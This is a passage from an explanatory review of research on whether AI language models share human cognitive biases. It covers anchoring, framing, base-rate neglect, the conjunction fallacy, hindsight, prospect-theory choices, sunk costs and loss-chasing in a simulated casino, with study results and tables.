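Even when a model doesn't know the answer, moving toward the anchor may be reasonable. A manager whose colleague asks "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" might well conclude that a figure around 87% is under discussion. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* explains that experimenters generally tell human participants the anchor is random, because people would otherwise assume the experimenter had a good reason for choosing it. The marketing test gives the model no such warning, so part of any shift in its answers may come from a reasonable inference about the question.

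Jhang presented the same numbers in two ways, as the output of a random number generator and as figures from a reliable reference source. A model makes an error if it moves its answer toward a random number, but moving toward a figure from a reliable source is reasonable if it has no better information. The difference between the two shifts shows whether the model takes account of where a number came from.

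Framing makes this problem harder because a speaker's choice of words can carry information. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) notes that a doctor may describe a treatment positively or negatively depending on the alternatives. A patient who feels better about "90% survive" than "10% die" may be responding to that information. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports that people often see nothing unreasonable in responding differently to the two wordings, and that hearing arguments on both sides does little to change their views.

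This is partly a dispute about what counts as correct reasoning, which no prompt can settle. But a prompt can state that the wording was chosen at random, which rules out the explanation that the model reasonably treated the wording as a hint. Jhang did this with default options, telling the model that a random process had set the default and that switching cost nothing.

### Comparing models with people

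To call a model more or less biased than people, researchers need a human figure, and they often take one from an old study. Bose uses 0.49 as the human anchoring index, well above the 0.31 from the wheel of fortune. A model that scored 0.4 would be less biased than people by one figure and more biased by the other. The participants, questions and anchors all differed, and even the formula may have, since the original index doesn't use logarithms. (Without them the wheel of fortune gives 0.36.)

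A human error rate also combines answers from many people who each answered once or a few times, while a model's error rate often comes from asking one model repeatedly. If 37% of human answers are wrong, some people may be wrong every time and others never. The same rate from one model answering the same question means that the model's own answers vary.

Researchers can compare people and models more fairly by giving both the same questions. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact wording, options and rating scale that human participants had seen. However, the models may have already read the published questions, and they may favour options with certain positions or labels. For the cleanest comparison, researchers would write new questions, shuffle the options, and recruit new participants to answer them alongside the models. This is slower and more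 expensive than reusing human results published decades ago.

### Right, wrong as people are, or wrong in another way

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models twelve tasks based on classic problems, repeating each task ten times per model. The models are now out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the study shows why marking answers right or wrong isn't enough.

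One of the tasks was the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. A player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different one with no prize behind it and offers the player the chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but people typically think it makes no difference. A model that gave the same answer would be making the human mistake, but the human bias wouldn't explain an answer that staying wins two times out of three.

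| Model | Correct | Wrong as people are | Wrong in another way | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude 2 | 65.0% | 12.5% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| Bard | 59.2% | 8.3% | 32.5% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.3% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.2% | 3.3% | 70.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.7% | 16.7% | 60.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.0% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.7% |

Every model made more errors of other kinds than human-like ones. Many of these other errors were failures of arithmetic or logic. Google's Bard, for example, correctly worked out that it had to turn over two letters to check a rule, then named only one of them in its final answer. The models were also inconsistent from run to run. GPT-4 got the Linda problem, the best-known test of the conjunction fallacy, right in six runs out of ten.

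The totals don't show some human-like behaviour on particular tasks. On the Linda problem, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and the smallest Llama model each gave the typical human wrong answer in at least six of ten runs.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also describe an earlier study by Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues, who called the three kinds of answer correct, intuitive and atypical. As OpenAI's models grew, their answers went from mostly atypical to mostly intuitive, and then to mostly correct. Counting only correct answers would have missed the middle stage, when the models had become capable enough to make the same mistake people make.

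### What "human-like" can mean

A model has a "human-like" bias in the loosest sense if it gives the same wrong answer as people. This is weak evidence of anything deeper, since gpt-oss-120B could do it when the prompt mentioned Asch.

Evidence that a model shares a human bias would be more convincing if the same conditions made the error more or less common in both people and models. People do better on some classic problems when the question is clearer, so Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi included clearer versions of three of them. Only one, about what a positive AIDS test implies, seemed to become easier for the models, except the Llama models. The researchers suggest that the models had seen the classic versions in training. But six of the seven models already answered the classic Monty Hall problem correctly every time, so a clearer version could not improve their results, which makes the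 comparison less informative.

In the strongest sense, a model has a human bias if its error has the same internal cause as the human one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examined models as they chose between the correct answer and one that matched the anchor, and linked the anchor's influence to particular pathways between parts of the network. Huang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity associated with several kinds of bias. When they altered the models' activity along these patterns, a technique called *steering*, biased responses fell by 26 to 32%. The patterns in two models had almost nothing in common, but this doesn't show that the causes differ, because separately trained networks need not encode the same thing in the same way.

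Neither study compares a model's workings with a person's, and researchers don't agree on what causes many biases in people. For instance, the two rival explanations of the conjunction fallacy predict the same average answers. So it's much easier to find out whether a model makes a human error than whether the error has the same cause as in people. A model might turn down good bets as often as a nervous investor because it has a state that works like nervousness, or because it has read a lot of text by nervous investors. A paired-prompt test would give the same score in both cases.

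## Do AI models make the classic errors of probability and estimation?

In people, the errors that seem to depend least on emotion are errors about how likely or how large something is, so a machine with nothing like emotion might make them anyway. Researchers look for these errors with *belief tasks*, which ask what is true or probable. (*Choice tasks* ask which option to take.)

Early language models made most of these errors, sometimes more often than people. The leading models of late 2026 make few of them on clearly worded questions. But some errors return when the wording changes, and smaller models can still be far off.

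### An example of each error

*Base-rate neglect* means ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test for it comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease (the hit rate) and 10% of people who don't (the false positive rate). If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

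Many people answer something close to 90%. The easiest way to see why this is wrong is to count. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, but 10% of them, or 990, test positive too. So there are 1,080 positive results, and only 90 of them belong to people with the disease. The answer is 90/1,080, or 8.3%. Bayes' rule does the same calculation with probabilities:

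P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.108 = 0.083

The test is still informative, because a positive result raises the probability from 1% to over 8%. But healthy people are so much more common that false positives outnumber true positives by eleven to one.

Anchoring happens when an irrelevant number, like the one from the wheel of fortune, pulls an estimate toward it. The usual example of the conjunction fallacy is Linda, who is described as outspoken, bright and politically active. People are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. They tend to choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

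*Hindsight bias* is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. A manager who gave a product launch a 40% chance of success may, after it succeeds, remember giving it 60 or 70%.

People also judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call *belief bias*. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though the conclusion is false. "All cats are animals; some animals are pets; so some cats are pets" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true, because if people kept only dogs, the premises would still be true but the conclusion would be false. People are too ready to reject arguments like the first and accept arguments like the second.

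### What early models got wrong

Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 several of these problems in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022). It chose the feminist bank teller and gave the usual human answer to Tversky and Kahneman's hospital question, that the large and small hospitals would have about the same number of days on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. But its answer was roughly right on a base-rate problem that people usually get wrong. Discussions of these problems were very likely in GPT-3's training data, so its answers, right and wrong, may come partly from memory.

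GPT-3.5 did worse than people on a simpler conjunction. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans* (2023) reports that it chose "an artist who likes to read" over "an artist" as the more likely description in 18 of 20 trials, while 10 of 20 people made the same choice. The ten people who answered correctly all explained that the conjunction had to be less likely. The one time GPT-3.5 chose "an artist", its explanation didn't mention this.

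Researchers can also check a model's probabilities against equations that must hold whatever the facts are. For any two events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of B must equal the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke such rules, and in the same systematic ways as people.

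Anchoring was common too. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions with a high or low number as a hint. Of 162 differences between the answers, all but 11 were in the direction of the hint. Six small open models in *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) shifted by a median of 7 percentage points, compared with 20 for the people who saw the wheel of fortune. But the human figure comes from a single question, which isn't enough to show that these models were less susceptible. Most of the models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) anchored at least as strongly as people do, though reasoning models were the least affected.

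Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found something like belief bias in models of this period. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), both models and people reasoned more accurately when a problem's content supported the logical answer.

### How often models choose the biased answer

Knipper and colleagues ran a much larger test in September 2025. They wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases, made 25 versions of each by filling in different details, and gave every version to 45 models at five levels of detail. The share of responses that matched the bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

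Even the best model gave biased answers about a sixth of the time, but the rate in ordinary use could be very different because the scenarios were written to elicit bias. This average also combines very different rates for different biases. o4-mini chose the biased answer in only 2% of the questions about availability, but in 28% of those about anchoring and 28% of those about representativeness.

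The measure counts how often a model picks the answer that the researchers labelled as biased. It doesn't compare two versions of the same question, as a paired-prompt test does. A model that guessed would sometimes pick the biased answer by chance, and an irrelevant answer counts in the model's favour because only biased answers count against it.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one question, Benjamin dressed casually and had tattoos, James dressed formally, and the model had to decide which of them was more likely to be a photographer, or whether it could be either. Google's Gemma 2 9B chose Benjamin. Its explanation was that clothing doesn't settle someone's profession, but that his style was more common in creative fields. Knipper and colleagues count this as bias and "it could be either" as the unbiased answer. But if photographers dress casually more often than other people,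 and nothing else distinguishes the two men, Benjamin is more likely to be the photographer. The evidence is weak, but the model only had to decide who was more likely. Representativeness was one of the biases that models did worst on, so questions like this could noticeably affect the overall rates.

These results are good evidence that many models gave stereotyped or anchored answers in 2025 and that larger models generally did so less. They are weaker evidence of how often models depart from probability theory. The study's newest models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind those available now.

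### Base rates in tables and in stories

Jhang tested newer models in October and November 2026. For most of the errors, the models gave numerical answers that could be compared with a known standard. The table shows the average results when the model gave a single estimate. "Low" and "high" are two reasoning settings of the same Gemini model.

| Model | Base-rate error (points) | Anchoring index for a random number | Hindsight shift (points) | Conjunction excess, asked separately (points) | Conjunction excess, asked together (points) |
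|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.002 | −0.03 | −2.3 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.002 | 0.02 | −3.2 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.002 | 0.04 | −1.9 | 0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.002 | 0.03 | −4.0 | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.022 | 0.95 | −7.8 | 13.0 | −2.8 |

The hindsight shift is the change in a model's estimate after it learns the outcome, when the prompt tells it to set the outcome aside. The conjunction excess is the probability the model gives to two things together minus the probability it gives to the less typical one alone. It should never be above zero.

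The base-rate results are the clearest. Jhang wrote new scenarios with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% and two levels of test accuracy, and one combination has the same numbers as the disease example. Every model was almost exactly right. Even Qwen3-8B, a small model with its reasoning mode switched off, was off by an average of 0.02 percentage points. Someone who answered 90% to the disease question would be off by nearly 82 points. People do better on these problems with counts, such as 100 people out of 10,000, than with percentages, but the models did equally well with both.

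These questions set out the necessary figures clearly, and the models could show their working before giving the answer on the last line. The results show that a model can recognise a textbook problem and do the arithmetic. In a follow-up, Jhang put the figures into eight short stories and asked five models for a single estimate. gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model, was still almost exactly right. The other four, answering without a reasoning mode, were wrong by 11 to 26 points on average across several answer scales.

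Qwen3-8B, which had been very accurate before, was off by 37 points on the ordinary 0-to-100 scale. Across four ways of asking, 14 of its 32 answers on that scale were close to one of the percentages in the story. This resembles the human error of answering with the test's hit rate. But the stories may not be the only cause, since the new answer format probably left less room to work through the problem.

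The leading models now almost never neglect the base rate on problems that state the base rate, the hit rate and the false positive rate. Small models can still neglect it when they have to pick the figures out of a story and answer immediately. These tests don't cover the common case where nobody mentions the base rate and the model has to account for it unprompted.

### Random numbers and trusted sources

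A random number had little or no average effect on GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their anchoring indices were all between −0.03 and 0.04, compared with 0.31 for the wheel of fortune. This is partly because the models often knew the answer. When Jhang screened them on a small set of questions without anchors, Claude knew 70% of the answers and the other two knew at least 80%.

Knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, at least for GPT-6.1 and Claude. When the same numbers were attributed to a reliable reference source, these two models' indices rose to 0.43 and 0.49. So their answers could still shift, but they didn't when the numbers came from a random number generator. Following the supposedly reliable source didn't make the answers more accurate, because its figures were wrong by a factor of 1.5.

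The results for the two open models are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 runs from about −0.2 to 2.2, which is too wide to conclude that the model simply repeated the anchor. For gpt-oss-120B the interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, so its average of 0.04 doesn't show that it resists anchors.

A model can resist an anchor and still be wrong. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* describes earlier research in which models could resist an anchor when they were confident in a wrong answer, but were swayed when they were unsure, even if their original answer was correct.

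Anchors in real use are rarely labelled as random. For example, developers often use one model to grade another's output, and the grader's prompt may include an earlier grade. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included an earlier score and related details. The largest fall was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the prompt also presented the work as a revision, so the earlier score may have caused only part of the fall. It could also be reasonable to treat someone else's score as evidence of quality, unless the grader is meant to give an independent second opinion.

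Changing an answer because the evidence came in a different order is harder to defend. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Poland. Each case had one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence, and the models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. Both models' ratings depended on which part came first, though the effect was weaker in GPT-5.2. The human participants in the original experiment, who included judges and prosecutors, made the same kind of error, giving higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. Asking GPT-4o for a provisional rating halfway through a case also affected its final rating, but the pattern differed from the human one.

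### What a model would have predicted

Jhang tested for hindsight bias with 90 short descriptions of situations, each with two possible outcomes. The model estimated how likely one outcome was. In a separate conversation, Jhang told the model that this outcome had happened and asked what it would have predicted from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would make the second estimate higher, but it was 2 to 4 points lower for GPT-6.1, Claude and Gemini. They may have overcorrected for knowing the outcome, though the experiment can't show whether that was the reason.

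Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, GPT-6.1's estimates were 48 points higher, which put them about 46 points above its original forecasts. Gemini's estimates rose by 11 points on the low setting and by less than 1 on the high setting, and Claude's rose by 4.

When Jhang revealed the outcome and then repeated the original forecasting question, GPT-6.1 answered 100% every time. A shift of 46 points would be extraordinarily large for hindsight bias, so it seems more likely that GPT-6.1 took the question to be about whether the outcome had happened, which the prompt had already stated. Claude and the high setting of Gemini averaged only about 75%, which makes sense if they still took the question as a request for a forecast. So the models show no ordinary hindsight bias when the instructions are clear, and when they aren't, a large shift may only reflect how the model understood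 the question.

### Conjunctions asked separately

One of Jhang's questions is about Tomasz, who spends nearly every weekend hiking with a camera and a bird guide. How likely is it that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club? GPT-6.1's answer was 2%. To be consistent, it would have to give at least a 2% chance that he drives a long-haul truck, whether or not he belongs to a birdwatching club.

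It is easy to avoid rating a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts when both statements are in the same prompt, because the model can compare them. It is harder when the model sees them in separate conversations. With separate conversations, the conjunction estimates of GPT-6.1, Claude and Gemini rose by 2 to 3 points relative to their estimates for the single statement, but on average were still not clearly above them. gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-8B showed the human fallacy, rating the conjunction about 10 and 13 points above the single statement. When these two models saw the statements together, they rated the conjunction lower on average.

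Costello and Watts explain in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) that the average estimate for a conjunction can be too high even if very few people commit the conjunction fallacy, and can look fine even if many do, so it is useful to count individual violations as well.

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions that American participants in an earlier study had answered before the 2020 US presidential election. The questions asked for the chances of Biden or Trump winning particular states and combinations of states. The researchers put them to GPT-5 553 times, each time asking it to answer as a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the participants.

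People rated a conjunction as more likely than at least one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. In over a third of their errors, people rated the conjunction as more likely than both parts, while GPT-5 did so in only 0.5% of its errors. GPT-5 was also much more consistent about opposite outcomes. Its estimates for Trump and Biden winning the same state almost always added up to 100%, while people's totals were off by an average of 25 points.

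Random variation could explain many of GPT-5's remaining violations. Its average estimates imply about a 68% chance of Trump winning Ohio and a 91% chance of him winning Missouri. His chance of winning both can't be more than 68%, but it should be only slightly lower, because if he won Ohio he would almost certainly win Missouri too. An estimate a point or two too high would therefore count as a violation, while a double violation would require an error of more than 20 points. Small random errors would cause a fair number of single violations and hardly any double ones, which is what the researchers found.

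Imannezhad and colleagues think random variation is a poor explanation, because GPT-5's results were very uniform. The simulated people who broke the rule for "and" more often also broke the corresponding rule for "or" more often, with a correlation of 0.97, while in real people the two were unrelated. This could mean that a single process causes both errors, but the researchers acknowledge that the correlation may only result from the very low error rates.

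GPT-5 also had to give its first impression, with access to only its last seven answers. Imannezhad and colleagues argue that imitating people should, if anything, have made human errors more common, so the comparison is conservative. GPT-5 also had access to the 2020 election result, which might have made its answers more consistent. To check, the researchers asked about the 2028 election without naming any candidates. The violation rate fell further, to 12.9%, so access to the 2020 result is unlikely to explain the low rate.

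Newer models commit the conjunction fallacy far less often than GPT-3.5, which chose the wrong answer 18 times out of 20, but they still make the error. They are most likely to make it when they can't detect that they are rating two related statements.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by guessing more than once and averaging the guesses. Jhang tried a version of this on AI models, asking for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. For the question about Tomasz, GPT-6.1 gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%, compared with its earlier single answer of 2%.

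Asking for several estimates didn't reliably make the models more accurate. It increased Claude's average error on the base-rate questions from 0.002 to 1 point. When the prompt revealed an outcome and repeated the forecasting question, asking for several estimates moved Claude's answers 4 points closer to 100%, but gpt-oss-120B's about 11 points further away.

In a later experiment on four models, including Qwen3-8B, the average base-rate error was 5.1 points when the models gave one estimate, 7.8 when they gave several, and 10.5 when they gave several with weights. Asking for weights seems to have made the estimates themselves worse, because ignoring the weights and taking a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points.

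Asking for several weighted estimates did help with a different kind of question, in which the model had to combine the success rates of two groups and the prompt sometimes gave failure rates instead. The average error fell from 7.9 points to 2.1, although one model, Gemma 4, accounted for most of the improvement. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic helped more than either format, reducing the average error to 0.8 points on the base-rate questions and to zero on the two-group questions.

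## Do AI models make the errors of choice that people blame on feeling?

People turn down good bets because they are afraid of losing, keep spending on a failing project because they can't face having wasted what they already spent, and bet more after a loss because they want to win their money back. If feeling causes these errors, a machine with nothing like emotion should rarely make them.

AI models make some of these errors and avoid others. Most leading models of 2024 switched between a safe option and a gamble when only the description of the options changed. In a simulated casino, some small models often kept betting until they had nothing left. But a newer model almost completely ignored sunk costs.

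A human-like choice can have several explanations. The model may have a stable preference, which should persist when the question is reworded. It may be imitating text by or about people, and then the effect should be strongest when the question resembles a famous experiment or a familiar kind of story. Or it may be reacting to something superficial, such as which option comes last.

### One bet described in two ways

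In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine they had just received 1,000 and had to choose between a sure 500 more and a coin flip for another 1,000 or nothing. Most took the sure 500. In a second version, people imagined they had received 2,000 and had to choose between a sure loss of 500 and a coin flip to lose 1,000 or nothing. Most chose the coin flip.

| Starting gift | Final sum with the sure option | Final sum with the coin flip |
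|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 | 2,000 or 1,000, equally likely |
| 2,000 | 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000, equally likely |

The two choices are the same. *Expected utility theory*, the usual standard in economics, assigns a utility to each final amount of wealth, multiplies that utility by the probability of ending up with that amount, and adds up the results. A person who follows the theory can like or dislike risk, but has to make the same choice both times.

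Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is *prospect theory*, which holds that people value gains and losses from a reference point (here, the gift) instead of final wealth. They also become less sensitive as the amounts grow, so losing a second 500 hurts less than losing the first. As a simple illustration, let a gain of x be worth √x and a loss of x be worth −2√x, where the 2 stands for loss aversion:

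- Sure gain of 500: √500 = 22.4. Coin flip for 1,000: ½ × √1,000 = 15.8.
- Sure loss of 500: −2 × √500 = −44.7. Coin flip on losing 1,000: ½ × −2 × √1,000 = −31.6.

The sure option comes out ahead in the first comparison and the coin flip in the second, as in the experiment. The switch comes from diminishing sensitivity rather than loss aversion, because the 2 multiplies both options in the second choice and doesn't change which is better. Evidence from brain damage ties emotion much more firmly to loss aversion than to framing, so a model that switches on this pair makes a human error that doesn't clearly require fear.

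### More advanced models made more human choices

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave this pair and fifteen other classic problems to twelve models: a large model, a smaller one of the same generation, and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Six problems were about choice and ten were about belief. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

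An answer counted as rational if it fitted expected utility theory or, for beliefs, the rules of probability and logic. It counted as human-like if it made the same error most people make. The table gives the percentage of the four large models' answers to the choice problems that were human-like.

| Choice problem | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paired gamble above | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
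| Loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Giving small probabilities too much weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow framing (judging a choice in isolation) | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion (avoiding bets with unknown odds) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (being impatient now but patient about later dates) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

Both halves of the paired gamble were in one prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately. The models could therefore have detected that the final sums matched, but three of the four switched choices every time.

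Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six choice problems, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on five. On the belief problems, however, the larger and newer Gemini model made fewer errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash managed five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

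Across the four families, large models gave rational answers to choice problems 33 percentage points less often than small ones, and to belief problems 24 points more often. Human-like choices rose by 22 points with size, which wasn't statistically significant, and by 27 points from older to newer models, which was. The evidence that larger models depart further from expected utility theory is therefore stronger than the evidence that they choose more like humans, but six problems is a small sample.

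The models differed on loss aversion, the error in the table most closely tied to emotion. GPT-4 scored perfectly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human answer 88% of the time. Gemini presumably had no more emotion than GPT-4, so a lack of emotion probably doesn't explain GPT-4's score.

Bini and colleagues also showed some of the models 1,000 share-price charts and asked how much to invest. People put more money into a share when the most eye-catching days on its chart were good ones. Larger models came closer to this pattern than smaller ones, which the researchers take as further evidence that larger models choose more like people. But the smaller models had leaned slightly the other way. On the main measure, only the larger Claude model leaned in the human direction, while the larger GPT and Gemini models were only closer to zero effect than their smaller versions.

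### Preference, memory or role-play

Bini and colleagues conjecture that models make human-like choices partly because post-training rewards the answers people prefer, and people may prefer answers that match their own attitude to risk. For beliefs, they suggest that more data and computing power help a model find the statistically correct answer. They didn't test either idea.

Larger models may also have memorized the original experiments better, and the prompts stayed close to the published wording. One attempt to correct the models fits this explanation. Bini and colleagues gave them a summary of prospect theory's findings about human error and told them to avoid those mistakes. On the three related problems, rational answers fell by 29 points compared with a prompt that only asked for rationality. The text about human bias seems to have prompted human-like answers even though it was presented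 as a warning.

Memory can't be the full explanation, because the belief problems are just as famous and the large models mostly got them right. The difference may arise because textbooks give a correct answer to the two-hospital problem but often present the paired gamble as a finding about what people prefer. A model that learned from both would solve the hospital problem correctly but choose as people do in the gamble.

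The models might also have been answering as an ordinary person by default, in which case giving them a different role should have changed their answers a lot. But telling them to answer as a rational investor who uses expected utility increased rational answers by only 4.3 points on choice problems and 3.3 on belief problems. Telling them to answer as a real-world retail investor reduced rational choices by 3.9 points.

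Some of these choices may not be errors. Someone who refuses a bet with unknown odds may just be cautious, and someone who turns down a favourable bet because losing would make them miserable may be right about what is good for them. On the paired gamble, Bini and colleagues count only the sure option as rational, but a person who enjoys risk could take the coin flip both times without being inconsistent.

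An AI model usually isn't risking its own money, so the relevant attitude to risk is that of the person it advises. A somewhat loss-averse model could suit a loss-averse client. But advice that changes when the same final sums are described differently serves no client well, so the switch is the clearest error in the table.

All twelve models date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones may choose differently. In Bose's 2026 experiments, naming the framing experiment in the prompt could lead gpt-oss-120B to show a framing effect, much as naming Asch made it conform, so the effect looks more like imitation than preference.

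### Money already spent

Suppose a firm has spent $9 million on a product and needs another $1 million to finish it. If the finished product will bring in $800,000, the firm should stop, because finishing would lose a further $200,000. The $9 million is gone either way, and letting it influence the decision is the *sunk-cost fallacy*.

Management researchers call the same tendency *escalation of commitment*. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several explanations for it in humans, including a feeling that the project is nearly complete and a sense of personal responsibility for starting it. Other common explanations are pride and the regret people expect to feel, so this is a good test of whether a machine without feelings avoids the error.

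Studies of how sunk costs affect AI models' choices have had different results. According to the *CogBias* paper by Huang and colleagues, Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that models recommended continuing with failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when the expected value favoured stopping. Bose found little or no effect in gpt-oss-120B. Bose ran twelve versions of the test, varying the content, whether the prompt named the experiment, and the personality the model had to adopt. With 160 responses for each version, the effect was exactly zero in nine versions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others. Bose also cites a recent study of eight models in which the effect was negligible.

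Bose suggests that the motives behind the human error, such as pride and anticipated regret, may have no counterpart when a model answers a written question, but adds that a behavioural test can't establish this. Another good explanation is that "ignore sunk costs" is a standard lesson in introductory economics, and a model that has read it thousands of times could apply it whether or not it had anything like regret. Many people who have learned the rule still find it hard to follow, so a lack of regret might help a model follow it, but these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

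### Chasing losses in a simulated casino

A gambler who bets more to win back lost money is also basing a new decision on past losses. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested six small or older models on a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100. A bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so every dollar bet returned 90 cents on average, and the best way to keep the money was not to play.

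Every bet was $10 in half of the games, while in the other half the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100. The table shows the share of games that ended in bankruptcy, out of 1,600 for each model and type of bet.

| Model | Fixed $10 bets | Model chooses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
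| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |

This comparison exaggerates the effect of choice, because losing $100 takes at least ten $10 bets, and with fixed bets the models stopped after two to nine rounds on average. Lee and colleagues therefore ran fairer versions with the same maximum bet. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when the rules set its bet at $70 every round, in 5% when it chose one bet of up to $70 and had to keep to it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round.

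Llama's bets were smaller in the last version, averaging about $31 instead of $68, but it played about 16 rounds per game instead of one. At an average loss of 10 cents per dollar bet, that is roughly $49 a game instead of $7. Continuing to play ruined it, and it placed another bet after its first loss in every game.

The models also raised their bets after losing, as loss chasers do. In the main experiment, models that could choose their bets increased the share of their remaining money that they bet by an average of 58% after a single loss. When bets were fixed at $10, the share rose by only 10%, because the same $10 came out of a smaller balance. Some of the models' written reasoning also resembled that of human gamblers. GPT-4o-mini mentioned "the need to recover from the previous loss" in a related investment game, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that three losses in a row suggested a cold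 streak.

In the investment game, asking the models to set their own target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. The targets didn't work as stopping points. Even by a strict count, the models raised them during play in about a quarter to a third of games.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe this behaviour and don't claim that the models felt a craving. They also steered two open models by taking the difference between the internal activity before bold bets and before cautious ones, then adding it while the models were deciding. The models then bet a larger share of their money. But because the researchers derived this difference from the size of the bets, it could reflect a state resembling excitement, a learned story about a reckless gambler, or just a tendency to write larger numbers.

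Lee and colleagues added up to five elements to the prompt, such as a request to maximise the reward or a hint about hidden patterns. In the four models they analysed for this, when the models chose their own bets, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with none of the additions to 59% with all five. A stable taste for gambling shouldn't depend this much on the prompt.

To test for imitation, Lee and colleagues put a worked example of a cautious or a reckless player into the prompt. Among the three models available only through their developers' services, the reckless example clearly increased bankruptcies in one of six comparisons. It made almost no difference to the two open models. They conclude that imitation explains little, but their test only covers copying an example in the prompt. Pretraining had already exposed the models to many stories about gamblers, and a prompt that opens in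 a casino and lists a run of losses encourages them to continue with the usual next scene, in which the gambler bets again.

The basic prompt gave neither the odds nor the payout, so a model that placed a few bets to find out wasn't obviously irrational. Betting was harder to excuse when the prompt explained that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. In a set of games with a $70 maximum, this explanation reduced the average gap in bankruptcy rates between chosen and fixed bets from 22 percentage points to 8. With chosen bets, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, but Llama's fell only from 82% to 47%.

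These models chased losses, while gpt-oss-120B ignored sunk costs. But gpt-oss-120B is much larger than the two open models here, and its test didn't involve a long game with a running record of losses. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

### Preferring to do nothing

People often judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal harm they allow by doing nothing. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, and a common explanation is that people feel more guilt or regret over what they did than what they let happen.

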